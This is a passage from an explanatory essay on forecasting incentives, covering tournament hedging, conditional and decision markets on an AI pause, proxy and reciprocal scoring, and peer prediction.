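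The same temptation arises with small probabilities. If a forecaster believes that the risk of a catastrophe is 1% and expects her rival to report 0.1%, she has a 1% chance of winning if she reports her honest estimate and a 99% chance if she reports 0.05%. Her rival can reason the same way, so each has a motive to undercut the other. They would have this motive even if the organizer were certain to pay the prize after a catastrophe.

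Contestants act on such incentives. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results told the organizers that he had modeled what his competitors would probably submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize. The Good Judgment Project, the tournament that produced the first superforecasters, gave the top 2% that title and paid for their travel to a conference. Some of them may have reached the top 2% partly by taking risks, which is one reason to judge forecasters on several years of results.

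Having many questions does not always make contestants honest, although organizers have often assumed it would. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proved this. In its example, one contestant knows whether each event has a probability of 10% or 90%, while everyone else knows nothing and says 50%. The expert is far ahead, so her main danger is bad luck. She improves her chance of winning by moving halfway toward the others and reporting 30% and 70%, which lowers her average score but makes her score less variable. Adding more questions does not remove this motive. Weak contestants instead benefit from more variable scores, since only an unusual result can put them in front. The paper also found that two contestants will be roughly honest if both have a real chance of winning and neither can predict the other's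 answers well.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can give every forecaster a strict incentive to be honest if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of the prize. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher being better. With two contestants, each starts with a 50% chance, and the organizer adds half the difference between their scores to the higher scorer's chance and subtracts it from the other's. The forecaster who believes 80% now has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and a 48.5% chance if she reports 100%. However, the less accurate contestant often wins. If there are many unrelated questions, the organizer can hold a lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster's chance of winning then approaches 100% as the number of questions grows.

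A lottery on a single question about extinction would be close to a coin toss. If humanity survived, a forecaster who had said 0.1% would have a 50.005% chance of beating one who had said 1%. The draw would be held only if humanity survived, so both forecasters would again do best by reporting zero.

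## Scoring claims about what a policy would cause

A government considering a pause in AI development needs to know how much the pause would change the risk of catastrophe. Nobody will observe that change. Forecasters may also answer a different question from the one the government means, because "the risk if there is a pause" can mean several things.

### What "the risk with a pause" can mean

Suppose a pause would halve the risk of catastrophe by 2100 whether advanced AI is hard or easy to control. Governments will see some warning signs, so they are much more likely to pause if AI is hard to control.

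| | AI is hard to control | AI is easy to control |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that governments pause | 60% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a pause | 20% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a pause | 10% | 0.5% |

The chance that AI is hard to control and governments pause is 12%, and the chance that it is easy to control and they pause is 4%. If they pause, the chance that AI is hard to control is therefore 75%, and the risk is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 0.5%, or 7.6%. If they don't, the chance that AI is hard to control is only 9.5%, and the risk is 2.8%. Someone who compared these two accurate forecasts might conclude that a pause nearly triples the risk.

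To decide whether to pause, the government needs to know the risk if someone imposed a pause now, regardless of the warning signs. Imposing it would not be evidence about whether AI is hard to control, so the chance that it is stays at 20%. The risk is then 2.4% with a pause and 4.8% without one. Statisticians write the conditional probability as P(catastrophe | pause) and the causal one as P(catastrophe | do(pause)).

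A historian in 2040 might ask what the risk would have been if governments had paused AI development in the 2020s. She knows they didn't, and takes that as evidence that AI is easy to control, so she answers 1.4%. Her answer would change again as she learned more. If humanity reached 2100 safely, and a pause could have prevented catastrophes but not caused them, her answer would be zero.

| Comparison | Risk with a pause | Risk without one |
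|---|---|---|
| Governments choose whether to pause | 7.6% | 2.8% |
| Someone imposes a pause now or rules it out | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Governments did not pause but could have | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Karger and colleagues describe the same problem with mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A mandate may reduce deaths, but a high death toll makes governments more likely to impose one. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could therefore reasonably predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* notes that economists face this problem whenever they study past policies, and that here it applies to future ones.

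If a question asks about a policy adopted next week and deaths six months later, the deaths can't have influenced the policy, but both may still have a common cause. The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, gives the example of an American president who orders the military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Forecasters might raise their estimates of nuclear war partly because the order suggests he is in a mood to take other risks. The bias can also make a policy look too good. A government cautious enough to pause AI might be careful in many other ways, so forecasters would expect a lower risk partly for those reasons.

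The median expert's forecasts of a 2% risk if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid are also conditional. Rapid progress might be a sign of fierce competition or weak regulation, so slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk from 10% to 2%.

### Questions whose condition is not met

If an organizer asks for the risk given a pause and governments do not pause, she normally voids the question. Forecasters get no score, and prediction market traders get their money back. As with random audits, a forecaster still does best by reporting her true credence, but here that is her credence in a catastrophe given a pause, the misleading 7.6%. Voiding also weakens her incentive to report it accurately. With a 16% chance of a pause, an error of ten percentage points worsens her expected score by 0.0016 instead of 0.01.

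Traders in a conditional market must also tie up money that they may get back without a profit. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the newsletter of the forecasting site Manifold, gives the example of a trader who can pay 50 cents for a ticket she thinks is worth 80. If there is a 50% chance that the organizer will void the market, her expected return is 30%. If there is only a 16% chance that the condition will be met, her expected return falls to just under 10%. A savings account paying 4% a year would earn that in less than two and a half years.

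If governments never pause, organizers can score only the forecasts of what happens without a pause. Even a long record of accuracy on those forecasts would not show that the forecasters were right about what a pause would have done.

### Letting forecasts choose the policy

The economist Robin Hanson proposed that organizations run a conditional market for each option, choose the option with the best forecast and void the other markets. According to his *My Best Idea* (2026), he first posted this idea of decision markets in April 1996, and he calls their use in government futarchy. If prices alone determine the choice, the choice should not reveal anything traders don't already know, which would remove the problem with the mask mandate.

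But traders can then influence which of their forecasts count. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind a 40% chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and voids the solar market, so she earns nothing. If she also falsely reports that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which she considers the worse investment, and pays her for improving the solar forecast.

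This could happen with AI policy too. A trader who notices a large error in the forecast for one policy can profit from correcting it only if the government adopts that policy, so she has a reason to make the alternatives look dangerous.

If the government will certainly not choose an option, a forecaster's expected score is the same whatever she says about it. In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (2011), Chen and Kash proved that an organizer can give a single expert a strict incentive to be honest about every option if each has some chance of being chosen, whatever she reports. They also proved that no scoring rule can do this for a large class of decision rules that exclude some options, including any rule that always picks the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues later proved that a decision market must also give every option some chance of being chosen to create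 this incentive.

A small chance is enough if the organizer divides each score by the probability of the option that the government chose. If that probability is π, the expected payment for the option is

π × (score/π) = score

If the organizer chooses among the options at random, giving each some chance, and divides the forecaster's score on the chosen option by the probability of choosing it, the forecaster's expected score is the same as if the organizer could observe and score the result of every option. Chen and colleagues compare the organizer to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If he picks the question at random and gives more weight to questions he was less likely to pick, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

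Suppose the forecasts favor a pause, and the government will pause with 99% probability. The organizer wants an incentive of $100 per point of Brier score for both options.

| Option | Chance of selection | Charge per point if selected | Expected charge per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 99% | $101 | $100 |
| No pause | 1% | $10,000 | $100 |

With a one-in-a-million chance of no pause, the charge would have to be $100 million a point, and few forecasters could pay it.

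### Why governments will rarely leave such choices to chance

Randomizing means sometimes choosing the option that looks worse. In the pause example, going without a pause adds 2.4 percentage points to the risk, so a 1% chance of doing so adds 0.024 percentage points. If a catastrophe kills at least 800 million people, that is more than 190,000 expected deaths, which is a lot of expected harm to accept for better forecasts.

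Forecasters would also have to believe that the government would accept an unlucky draw. If they expect officials to overrule it, the true chance of no pause is close to zero and the incentive disappears. A pause that requires several countries to agree is even harder to randomize, since one government's lottery cannot bind the others. Randomizing also doesn't make it any easier to collect penalties after extinction.

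*Decision Selection Bias*, a blog post by Hanson, suggests a less harmful version, in which the government randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise adopt. The reasoning is that failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. A reader objected that traders would need to bet specifically on what happens after a random rejection. Another problem is that, in the pause example, the existing policy is the dangerous one, so rejecting the pause 5% of the time would cause five times as many expected deaths as the 1% lottery.

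Randomizing is more practical for small decisions that people make many times. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes markets on two randomized trials that the markets' creator ran on himself, one of vitamin D₃ and one of the Pomodoro method of working in timed intervals. Because he randomized, the results could settle a causal question. A regulator could choose at random which AI deployments get extra inspections and see whether those deployments have fewer accidents. This would provide useful evidence about inspections but leave their effect on extinction unknown.

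A government that needs only a recommendation can avoid randomizing. Chen and colleagues show that it can pay a single expert so that she expects to earn the most by recommending the option that is best for the government. For example, it could promise her or her heirs $1,000 in 2100 if there has been no catastrophe. In the pause example, she would expect $976 if she recommended a pause and $952 if she didn't. This works even for extinction, because the payment is due only if there is no catastrophe. But the government would not learn how large she thinks the risk is with or without a pause, and the $24 difference is trivial compared with her existing interest in avoiding a catastrophe.

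### The dispute over futarchy

In 2025 Dynomight argued that conditional prices can mislead even when they determine the decision. Suppose coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B always lands on the same side, which has a 59% chance of being heads. An organizer sells tickets that pay $1 for heads, flips the coin whose tickets have the higher price and voids the other market. Coin A is the better choice, but traders may learn which side coin B lands on before the market closes. If it is tails, B's price will collapse and buyers will get their money back. If it is heads, they will win. A ticket on B is therefore worth more than 59 cents, possibly almost a dollar.

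Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, tested this with a market in which traders would learn the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. The price of B soon rose to about 90 cents. Dynomight also proved that no payment formula can fix the problem if the organizer returns everyone's money whenever the final price is below a fixed level. Two traders who disagree only about what would happen in the cases where money is returned have no reason to bid differently.

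Hanson agreed in his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, that the prices in these examples are badly biased. He attributed the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. An organization can avoid this by announcing a decision just before making it and by letting people with inside information trade. If it doesn't know when it will decide, it can hold a new market before each possible decision and include "wait" as an option. *Decision Selection Bias* reports that the bias is rarely large enough to reverse the market's advice, although the paper constructs a case in which a company keeps a chief executive it should dismiss.

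The Manifold newsletter mostly agreed with Hanson and compared the coin example to gerrymandering, a real defect of elections that careful design can limit. It also described a second experiment, in which Manifold users used conditional markets to choose their moves in rock-paper-scissors and beat one opponent 4–3. This is very weak evidence for futarchy, because random moves would win such a match half the time.

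Dynomight is right that conditional prices are not, in general, causal estimates, and Hanson is right that the bias disappears if the decision uses no information that the prices lack. A decision to pause AI is unlikely to meet this condition. Warning signs could appear at any time, some of them would be secret, and a government would be foolish to ignore them after the market closed. Hanson's precautions also do not remove the incentive to lie in the solar example, even though no new information arrives there. Chen and Kash note that this incentive disappears for traders who believe the final prices will be right whatever they report, but someone trading just before the close has little reason to believe that.

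Dynomight still wants more conditional markets and suggests treating their prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to view skeptically. Conditional forecasts can also help identify cruxes, since an event only needs to be informative to be a crux, whether or not it would cause anything.

### Asking about immediate implementation

Karger and colleagues propose asking the causal question directly. Forecasters first give the probability of an outcome as things stand, then its probability if the government implemented a policy immediately, with all else equal in the short run. They don't have to consider what political circumstances would lead to the policy. The word "immediately" matters because a forecast about, for example, a mask mandate a year from now also depends on how the pandemic develops during that year.

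The first answer is an imperfect baseline, because the government may adopt the policy later anyway. In the pause example, the risk as things stand is 3.6%, which includes the 16% chance that governments will pause. Subtracting the 2.4% risk under a pause gives an effect of 1.2 percentage points, half the true difference between pausing and not pausing. Karger and colleagues suggest a third question about the risk if the policy is not implemented immediately. Forecasters would answer 4.8% if they also assumed that no pause would come later.

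"All else equal" is harder to apply to a global pause than to masks. If nobody supports the pause, forecasters have to guess who would enforce it and whether developers would move elsewhere, and their guesses may differ. An organizer could write, "Suppose that tomorrow, for reasons unrelated to any new evidence about AI, every government bans the training of models larger than today's largest for five years and enforces the ban." This wording rules out treating the pause as a warning sign and specifies most of what forecasters would otherwise have to guess.

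The answer can't be observed, however well the question is worded. If governments don't impose a ban tomorrow, the organizer has to void the question. If they do, they will almost certainly have reasons related to AI, and nobody will see what would have happened without the ban. The organizer therefore needs another way to reward careful answers, such as having forecasters predict one another's estimates, as Karger and colleagues did in their study of COVID-19 policies.

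The person asking for forecasts can at least check which question a forecaster has answered. In the pause example, she would ask for the chance that AI is hard to control, the chance of a pause in each case and the four risks, then calculate the overall figures herself. If a forecaster says that a pause would halve the risk in both cases but gives 7.6% as the risk under an immediate pause, the forecaster has answered the conditional question by mistake.

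## Scoring forecasters by how well they predict one another

The simplest way to reward answers that nobody can check is to pay people when their answers match. Economists call this output agreement. Proxy scoring and reciprocal scoring are more elaborate versions designed to give people a better reason to be honest.

### Output agreement

According to Lehmann, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish were the first to propose and use such a scheme, in 2004. Their computer game was a cheap way to label large numbers of images. Two players saw the same image, typed words to describe it and earned a reward if their words matched. The game banned some words and paired players at random for each image, which made it hard for them to agree on a code.

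Output agreement works well when the right answer is one that most people would think of. In Lehmann's example, a player recognizes an Iberian lynx in a picture but thinks her partner has only a 10% chance of typing "Iberian lynx" and a 70% chance of typing "lynx". She should type "lynx", even though she knows a better answer. Waggoner and Chen proved in 2014 that an organizer can learn at most common knowledge this way, meaning the information that everyone knows everyone else has. Learning what only one forecaster has seen requires a different scheme.

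### Scoring against an average

Proxy scoring replaces the single partner with a crowd. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, start from the Brier score but use a proxy, such as the average forecast on the question, in place of the outcome. If a forecaster reports y and the proxy turns out to be c, her penalty is (y − c)². Let m be the value she expects c to have on average. Her expected penalty is then

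(y − m)² + the variance of c

If her report does not affect the proxy, she can change only the first term, so she does best by reporting m. She therefore has a reason to be honest only if m equals her credence, that is, if she considers the proxy unbiased. This is always true when the proxy is the real outcome, so the ordinary Brier score is a special case of proxy scoring.

The average of other people's forecasts often fails the test, even if they are all honest. Witkowski and colleagues describe a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that lands heads 20% of the time. Each forecaster flips it once in private, then forecasts whether a public flip will land heads. One who sees heads should think there is an 80% chance that the coin favors heads, so her probability of heads on the public flip is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. One who sees tails should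 say 32%.

Now suppose the organizer scores her against the average forecast. Having seen heads, she expects 68% of the others to have seen heads too. She therefore expects an average of 0.68 × 68% + 0.32 × 32%, or 56%, and should report that.

The average is too cautious because each report reflects only one flip, while the crowd as a whole has seen many. Witkowski and colleagues correct for this by raising the odds of the average to a power, as described earlier. The table shows how this changes the forecaster's best report when the crowd is large and honest.

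| What the organizer scores her against | Her best report after seeing heads |
|---|---|
| The public flip | 68% |
| The average forecast | 56% |
| The average with its odds squared | 62% |
| The average with its odds raised to the power 3.2 | 68% |

The right power depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If they had all watched the same flip, the average would already be correct, and any adjustment would make it worse.

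*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) compares proxy scoring with surrogate scoring, which corrects for bias in another way. The organizer uses the crowd's forecasts to guess whether the event will happen, estimates how often such guesses are wrong and adjusts the scores to compensate. Suppose the guesses are wrong 10% of the time, whatever the truth. When the guess is "yes", a forecaster's penalty is

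(0.9 × her penalty if the event happens − 0.1 × her penalty if it does not) / 0.8

and the two penalties swap places when the guess is "no". On average, this equals the penalty she would have received from the real outcome. The correction fails if the crowd would guess "no" whether or not the event was going to happen, because the guess then contains no information. That is a likely problem with very rare events.

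There is little evidence on how people respond to proxy scoring. Besides the encouraging study of unlikely events described earlier, Lehmann reviews one by Court and colleagues, who rewarded people more when their forecasts of Australian box office revenues were closer to the median forecast. These forecasts were better than random guesses but much less accurate than the same people's answers to other questions that the researchers scored against outcomes. However, those questions may have been easier.

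### Predicting a separate panel

In reciprocal scoring, an organizer divides forecasters with good track records into separate panels and rewards each forecaster for predicting the other panel's median. Karger and colleagues, who developed the method, illustrate its main risk with three forecasters who are asked how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a large prize if all three answers match and nothing otherwise, so they can win without doing any work if they all answer 0.

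If all three give the same answer, whether 0, 100 million or 500 million, nobody can gain by changing only their own answer, so each of these is an equilibrium. The organizer can't tell from their agreement whether they did any work, because he doesn't know which answer serious modeling would produce. The forecasters may also prefer the equilibrium that requires no work. If the prize is worth $100 to each of them and the modeling takes $30 worth of effort, they each gain $100 by agreeing on 0 but only $70 by doing the modeling and agreeing on 500 million.

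Now suppose Anna always does the modeling, and Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the group does, though they don't need to know who. Neither can win with 0 or 100 million, so they have to do the modeling too. Only the 500 million equilibrium remains, as long as the prize is worth the effort and people who do the modeling expect one another to reach the same answer.

One diligent person is enough here because all three answers have to match. In practice, though, Karger and colleagues use the median of the other panel. If Anna's 11 colleagues on a 12-person panel answer 0, the median is 0 whatever she answers, and everyone on the other panel does best by answering 0. Ruling out the lazy equilibrium therefore requires forecasters to expect more than half of a panel to be diligent.

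If the organizer used the average instead, Anna's answer would raise it, and the others would adjust upward until they reached 500 million. But a crank who always said 10 billion could pull everyone to that answer in the same way. The median protects against cranks but makes it harder for a diligent minority to influence the result.

The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* also argues that if a tournament has many weak forecasters, the strong ones will predict the weak ones' answers and everyone will converge on those. This is why Karger and colleagues want to recruit superforecasters, who can expect the other panel to be good. They also suggest keeping the panels anonymous, so that friends on different panels can't agree on a number, and having outside judges rate the forecasters' explanations.

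Karger and colleagues propose large teams to deal with private information. Suppose a forecaster finds an obscure article and thinks each member of the other panel has an independent 10% chance of finding it. If that panel has 50 members, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so she should use the article in her forecast. This assumes that whoever finds it will persuade the rest of the panel. Large teams also don't help much with secrets. If the information is an unpublished test result at an AI company and each member has a one-in-1,000 chance of learning about it, there is a 95% chance that none of them will.

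The panels don't have to consist of superforecasters. Karger and colleagues cite Scoblic and others, who identified four schools of thought about China and argued that the best forecasters would be good at predicting what each school would say. An organizer could similarly ask forecasters to predict the median answer of people who are worried about AI and that of people who are not. A forecaster who predicted both well would show that she understood the disagreement, but her score would not depend on which side was right.

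### When agreement crowds out private information

Karger and colleagues support their method with a model in which each forecaster wants to be close to the truth for its own sake and also close to the average report, because that earns her a prize. The weight on the truth is α and the weight on agreement is π. If she dislikes both kinds of error in proportion to their squares, her best report is

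(α × E(truth) + π × E(average report)) / (α + π)

where E means the value she expects. (The formula in the paper leaves out the division by α + π, without which the weights would not add up to 1.)

Each forecaster researches the question and forms a private estimate, which is correct on average and becomes more precise with more effort. Karger and colleagues assume that before doing this research, forecasters consider every possible value equally likely. A forecaster's private estimate is then her best guess about both the truth and what the others have found, so if they report their estimates honestly, she should too. A bigger prize gives her a reason to work harder, but not to misreport her estimate.

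The result depends on forecasters having no informative common prior, but they usually have one because they have read the same articles and published estimates. Suppose everyone starts with an estimate of 2, and one forecaster's research gives her a private estimate of 10. If she trusts the two equally, her honest answer is 6.

She should also expect the other forecasters' private estimates to average 6, since that is her best guess about the truth. They will combine those estimates with the common estimate of 2, so if they are honest, she expects their reports to average 4. If 80% of her incentive is for agreement, her best report is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4, or 4.4. But the others can work this out too and will move their reports closer to 2, which gives her a reason to lower hers further.

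| What she thinks the others do | Average report she expects | Her best report |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Respond to honest reports | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Take one more step of the same reasoning | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Reach equilibrium | 2.7 | 3.3 |

In equilibrium, her private estimate moves her report from 2 to about 3.3, only a third as far as it should. A larger prize for agreement makes this worse. If 95% of the incentive is for agreement, she reports 2.4. If all of it is, she reports 2, so her forecast contains none of her private information and she has no financial reason to do research.

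The problem would go away if the panel she was predicting knew far more than she did. If she expected its median to be almost exactly right, her best guess about the median would be the same as her best guess about the truth, and she would report 6. An honest panel no better informed than she was would only stop the reasoning at the first row, where she reports 4.4.

### A test on questions with known answers

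In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions that would resolve by the end of the month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. For each question, participants gave the five values that they thought the true answer had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below.

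The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The Brier group competed for five $100 prizes for accuracy. The reciprocal group competed for the same prizes, but for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The control group's five prizes went to members drawn at random. A separate group of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions and competed on accuracy.

The main measure was the squared gap between a participant's middle number and the true value. The secondary measure was the sum of the squared gaps for all five numbers. Karger and colleagues scaled both so that the control group's average was 0. Lower scores are better, and the median control participant scored below 0 because a few very inaccurate people raised the average.

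| Group | Median error, middle number | Median error, all five numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, the reciprocal and Brier groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.40), and both were significantly more accurate than the control group. The typical reciprocal participant spent 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 41 in the Brier group and 37 in the control group. People probably took the task more seriously when they expected to be scored, even against other people's forecasts.

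This doesn't prove that the two methods work equally well. If we compare averages instead of medians, the reciprocal group beat the control group by 0.12 and the Brier group beat it by 0.18. Each group's average has a standard error of about 0.05, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

On the secondary measure, the reciprocal group did significantly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03). However, this measure doesn't reward honest answers, because squared error encourages people to give the average value they expect for every percentile. Suppose a forecaster thinks the temperature in New York has a 5% chance of being below 60 degrees, a 50% chance of being below 80 and a 95% chance of being below 100, and gives 70 and 90 for the two percentiles in between. If the temperature turns out to be 75, her squared errors add up to 1,125. If she had answered 80 all five times, they would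 have added up to 125. A rule that rewarded an honest 5th percentile would penalize each degree above the true temperature 19 times as heavily as each degree below it.

At least part of the Brier group's advantage on the secondary measure may come from following the scoring rule rather than from knowing more. Its instructions said that a narrower range could earn a better score, while the reciprocal group had to match the superforecasters' range. The Brier group's median answers covered a narrower range on eight of the ten questions and the same range on the other two.

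The study also made reciprocal scoring easier than it would be for a question that never resolves. The superforecasters were competing on real outcomes, so they had a reason to be honest whatever anyone else did. Two panels paid only to predict each other would not have that reason. Participants also did not know that the superforecasters were competing on real outcomes. Lehmann writes that nobody told them how the panel was scored, but according to the instructions in the paper's appendix, they were told that the superforecasters' scores would depend on matching one another and that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible.

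Participants also had little private information to withhold, because the researchers gave everyone a link to the same historical data and asked them to spend up to five minutes on each question. The experiment is good evidence that people will make an effort to predict a respected panel, but weak evidence about whether they would reveal something they thought the panel didn't know.

### Ranking COVID-19 policies

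In the second study, two panels actually predicted each other's answers. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. They asked them how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020, first as things stood and then if the government immediately introduced each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close her answers were to the other team's medians. Forecasters worked alone for the first four days, then could see their own team's median and discuss the questions with teammates.

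The table shows some of the results in two ways. The first column gives the median reduction in deaths that Karger and colleagues list for each policy. The second gives the median forecast without the policy minus the median forecast with it.

| Policy | Median reduction in deaths | Difference between the medians |
|---|---|---|
| Mask mandate, stay-at-home order and free masks together | 48,000 | 48,800 |
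| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 | 35,000 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 people | 22,250 | 23,900 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 | 30,000 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 | 18,200 |
| Federal contact tracing program | 8,500 | 18,300 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 people | 7,500 | 12,000 |
| $20 billion prize for a vaccine | 0 | 15,000 |

Both methods rank the combined policy first, but the vaccine prize saves either nobody or 15,000 people, depending on the column. The mask mandate also moves above the ban on gatherings of more than 10 people in the second column. A government could use these results to choose between very different policies but should not rely on the exact numbers or on small differences in rank.

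The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, so the rankings were not just noise. But the payment rule rewarded the teams for agreeing, and there was no comparison group with a different rule, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from good judgment. The teams also had access to the same research. *Mantic Monday 11/15* notes that the forecasters could have matched the best scientific paper on these policies by finding it and repeating its results.

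In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and estimated the average difference at 15%. Seven forecasters said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Three thought they might have information that the other team lacked. The sample is small, but the theory predicts these kinds of behavior.

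Nobody can check the forecasts for policies that governments did not adopt, but the baseline forecasts of deaths were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The forecasters had put the chance of more than 300,000 deaths in the whole year at only 5%. Errors like these don't necessarily make a ranking of policies wrong, because a forecaster can underestimate a pandemic and still know which measures work best. But they show that forecasters with excellent records can agree with one another and be badly mistaken.

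Karger and colleagues also compared the rankings with later research. In line with the forecasters' rankings, a study of 114 areas in Europe found that banning only large gatherings was among the least effective measures and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. But several studies found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, and the forecasters had considered these the most effective single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the order in their question was stricter than most real orders in the United States.

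In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed using reciprocal scoring for existential risk to elicit probabilities, judge which explanations are insightful, and identify which policies would reduce the risk most. A tournament that year used the method for questions including extinction from AI.

### Finding accurate forecasters early

Comparing people's forecasts can also help an organizer decide whom to ask. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) notes that past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy. But past accuracy takes a long time to measure. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, distinguishing skill from luck takes about 100 questions, and it took the original Good Judgment Project nine months. *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock,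 2023) presents a scoring method meant to identify skilled forecasters sooner.

Proxy scores are available as soon as people have made their forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) explain in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* why these scores might reveal skill. A crowd's combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' own forecasts, so someone whose independent forecasts are close to it is probably accurate too.

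Witkowski and colleagues tested this on data from the Good Judgment Project. They took 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. For each pair, they used the outcomes of 30 questions to decide who was the better forecaster, then checked whether scores on up to 30 other questions identified the same person. Because even 30 outcomes sometimes point to the wrong person, they adjusted the results for this error.

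With 30 questions, proxy scores identified the better forecaster about 73% of the time, compared with 82% for outcome-based scores. With four or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than outcome-based scores, probably because they depend less on luck. In the earlier example of a blocked AI release, a careless forecast of 0% gets a better Brier score than an honest 20% if no government acts. But if the crowd's forecast is 18%, the honest forecaster immediately gets the better proxy score.

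Proxy scores are most useful when few questions have resolved and the crowd is nearly unbiased. As more questions resolve, luck has less effect on scores based on outcomes, so the crowd's errors matter more. Suppose a crowd gives 5% to each of 100 unrelated events whose true probability is 1%. One forecaster says 1% every time and another says 5%. Scored on outcomes, the first forecaster would have the better Brier score about 92% of the time, but the second would always have the better proxy score, however many questions there were.

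The Good Judgment forecasters also had a reason to be honest, since the project judged them on outcomes. If the project had told them it would choose superforecasters by their closeness to the crowd, they could have raised their scores by copying the crowd, and the scores would have measured skill less well. An organizer can reduce this problem by collecting forecasts before people can see anyone else's, or by using proxy scores only for research and paying for accuracy on questions that resolve.

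Another approach is to measure intersubjective accuracy directly by asking people what they expect others to believe. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that small groups chosen for their intersubjective accuracy, and sometimes even single forecasters, can forecast about as accurately as much larger crowds. Ordinary tests can also help, and *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes one that takes an hour and explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy. An organizer could use either method to choose a panel for questions that will never resolve, although neither result shows that the skill extends to events decades away.

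Methods that reward closeness to the crowd tend to overlook people with unusual information. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom give the same answer while one gives a very different answer. A proxy score would rank that forecaster last, even though she might be the only one with new evidence. A contribution score, which measures how much less accurate the crowd would be without her, could show her value, but the organizer can calculate it only after the questions resolve.

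## Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

A forecaster with unusual evidence would have less reason to hide it if the organizer took into account how unusual it was. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to do this. The organizer uses one person's answer to predict another's, and pays the first person according to how good the prediction was rather than for giving the same answer.

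### Scoring an answer as a forecast of another answer

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) develops the peer prediction method for reviews of products, papers and proposals. Each reviewer reports only what she observed. From her report, the organizer calculates the probability of each possible report from a second reviewer, then uses a proper scoring rule to score those probabilities against the second reviewer's actual report.

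Suppose two forecasters separately examine an AI system. Before they start, both think there is a 30% chance that the danger is high. The evidence each of them finds will look alarming with a probability of 80% if the danger is high and 30% if it is not. Otherwise it will look calm. A forecaster who finds alarming evidence should raise her probability of high danger to 53%. For her, the chance that the other forecaster also found alarming evidence is then

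0.53 × 80% + 0.47 × 30% ≈ 57%

If her evidence looks calm, her probability of high danger falls to 11%, and the chance that the other forecaster found alarming evidence is 35%.

She only has to answer "alarming" or "calm". The organizer converts her answer into a probability that the other forecaster will say "alarming", using 57% if she answers "alarming" and 35% if she answers "calm". He then scores that probability with the log score. The table shows her expected scores if the other forecaster is honest.

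| What she found | Expected score for "alarming" | Expected score for "calm" |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming evidence | −0.68 | −0.78 |
| Calm evidence | −0.74 | −0.65 |

She does best by being honest in both cases, earning −0.67 on average. Honesty is best because the log score is proper and an honest answer leads the organizer to record exactly what she believes about the other report. The method requires her two possible findings to lead her to different beliefs about that report, but Miller and colleagues show that this fails only by coincidence.

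Peer prediction's advantage over output agreement appears when alarming evidence is rarer. If the initial chance of high danger were 10%, a forecaster with alarming evidence would see only a 41% chance that the other forecaster had found the same, so she would say "calm" if the organizer paid her for matching. Under peer prediction, her expected score is still higher if she says "alarming", but only by about 0.02 points.

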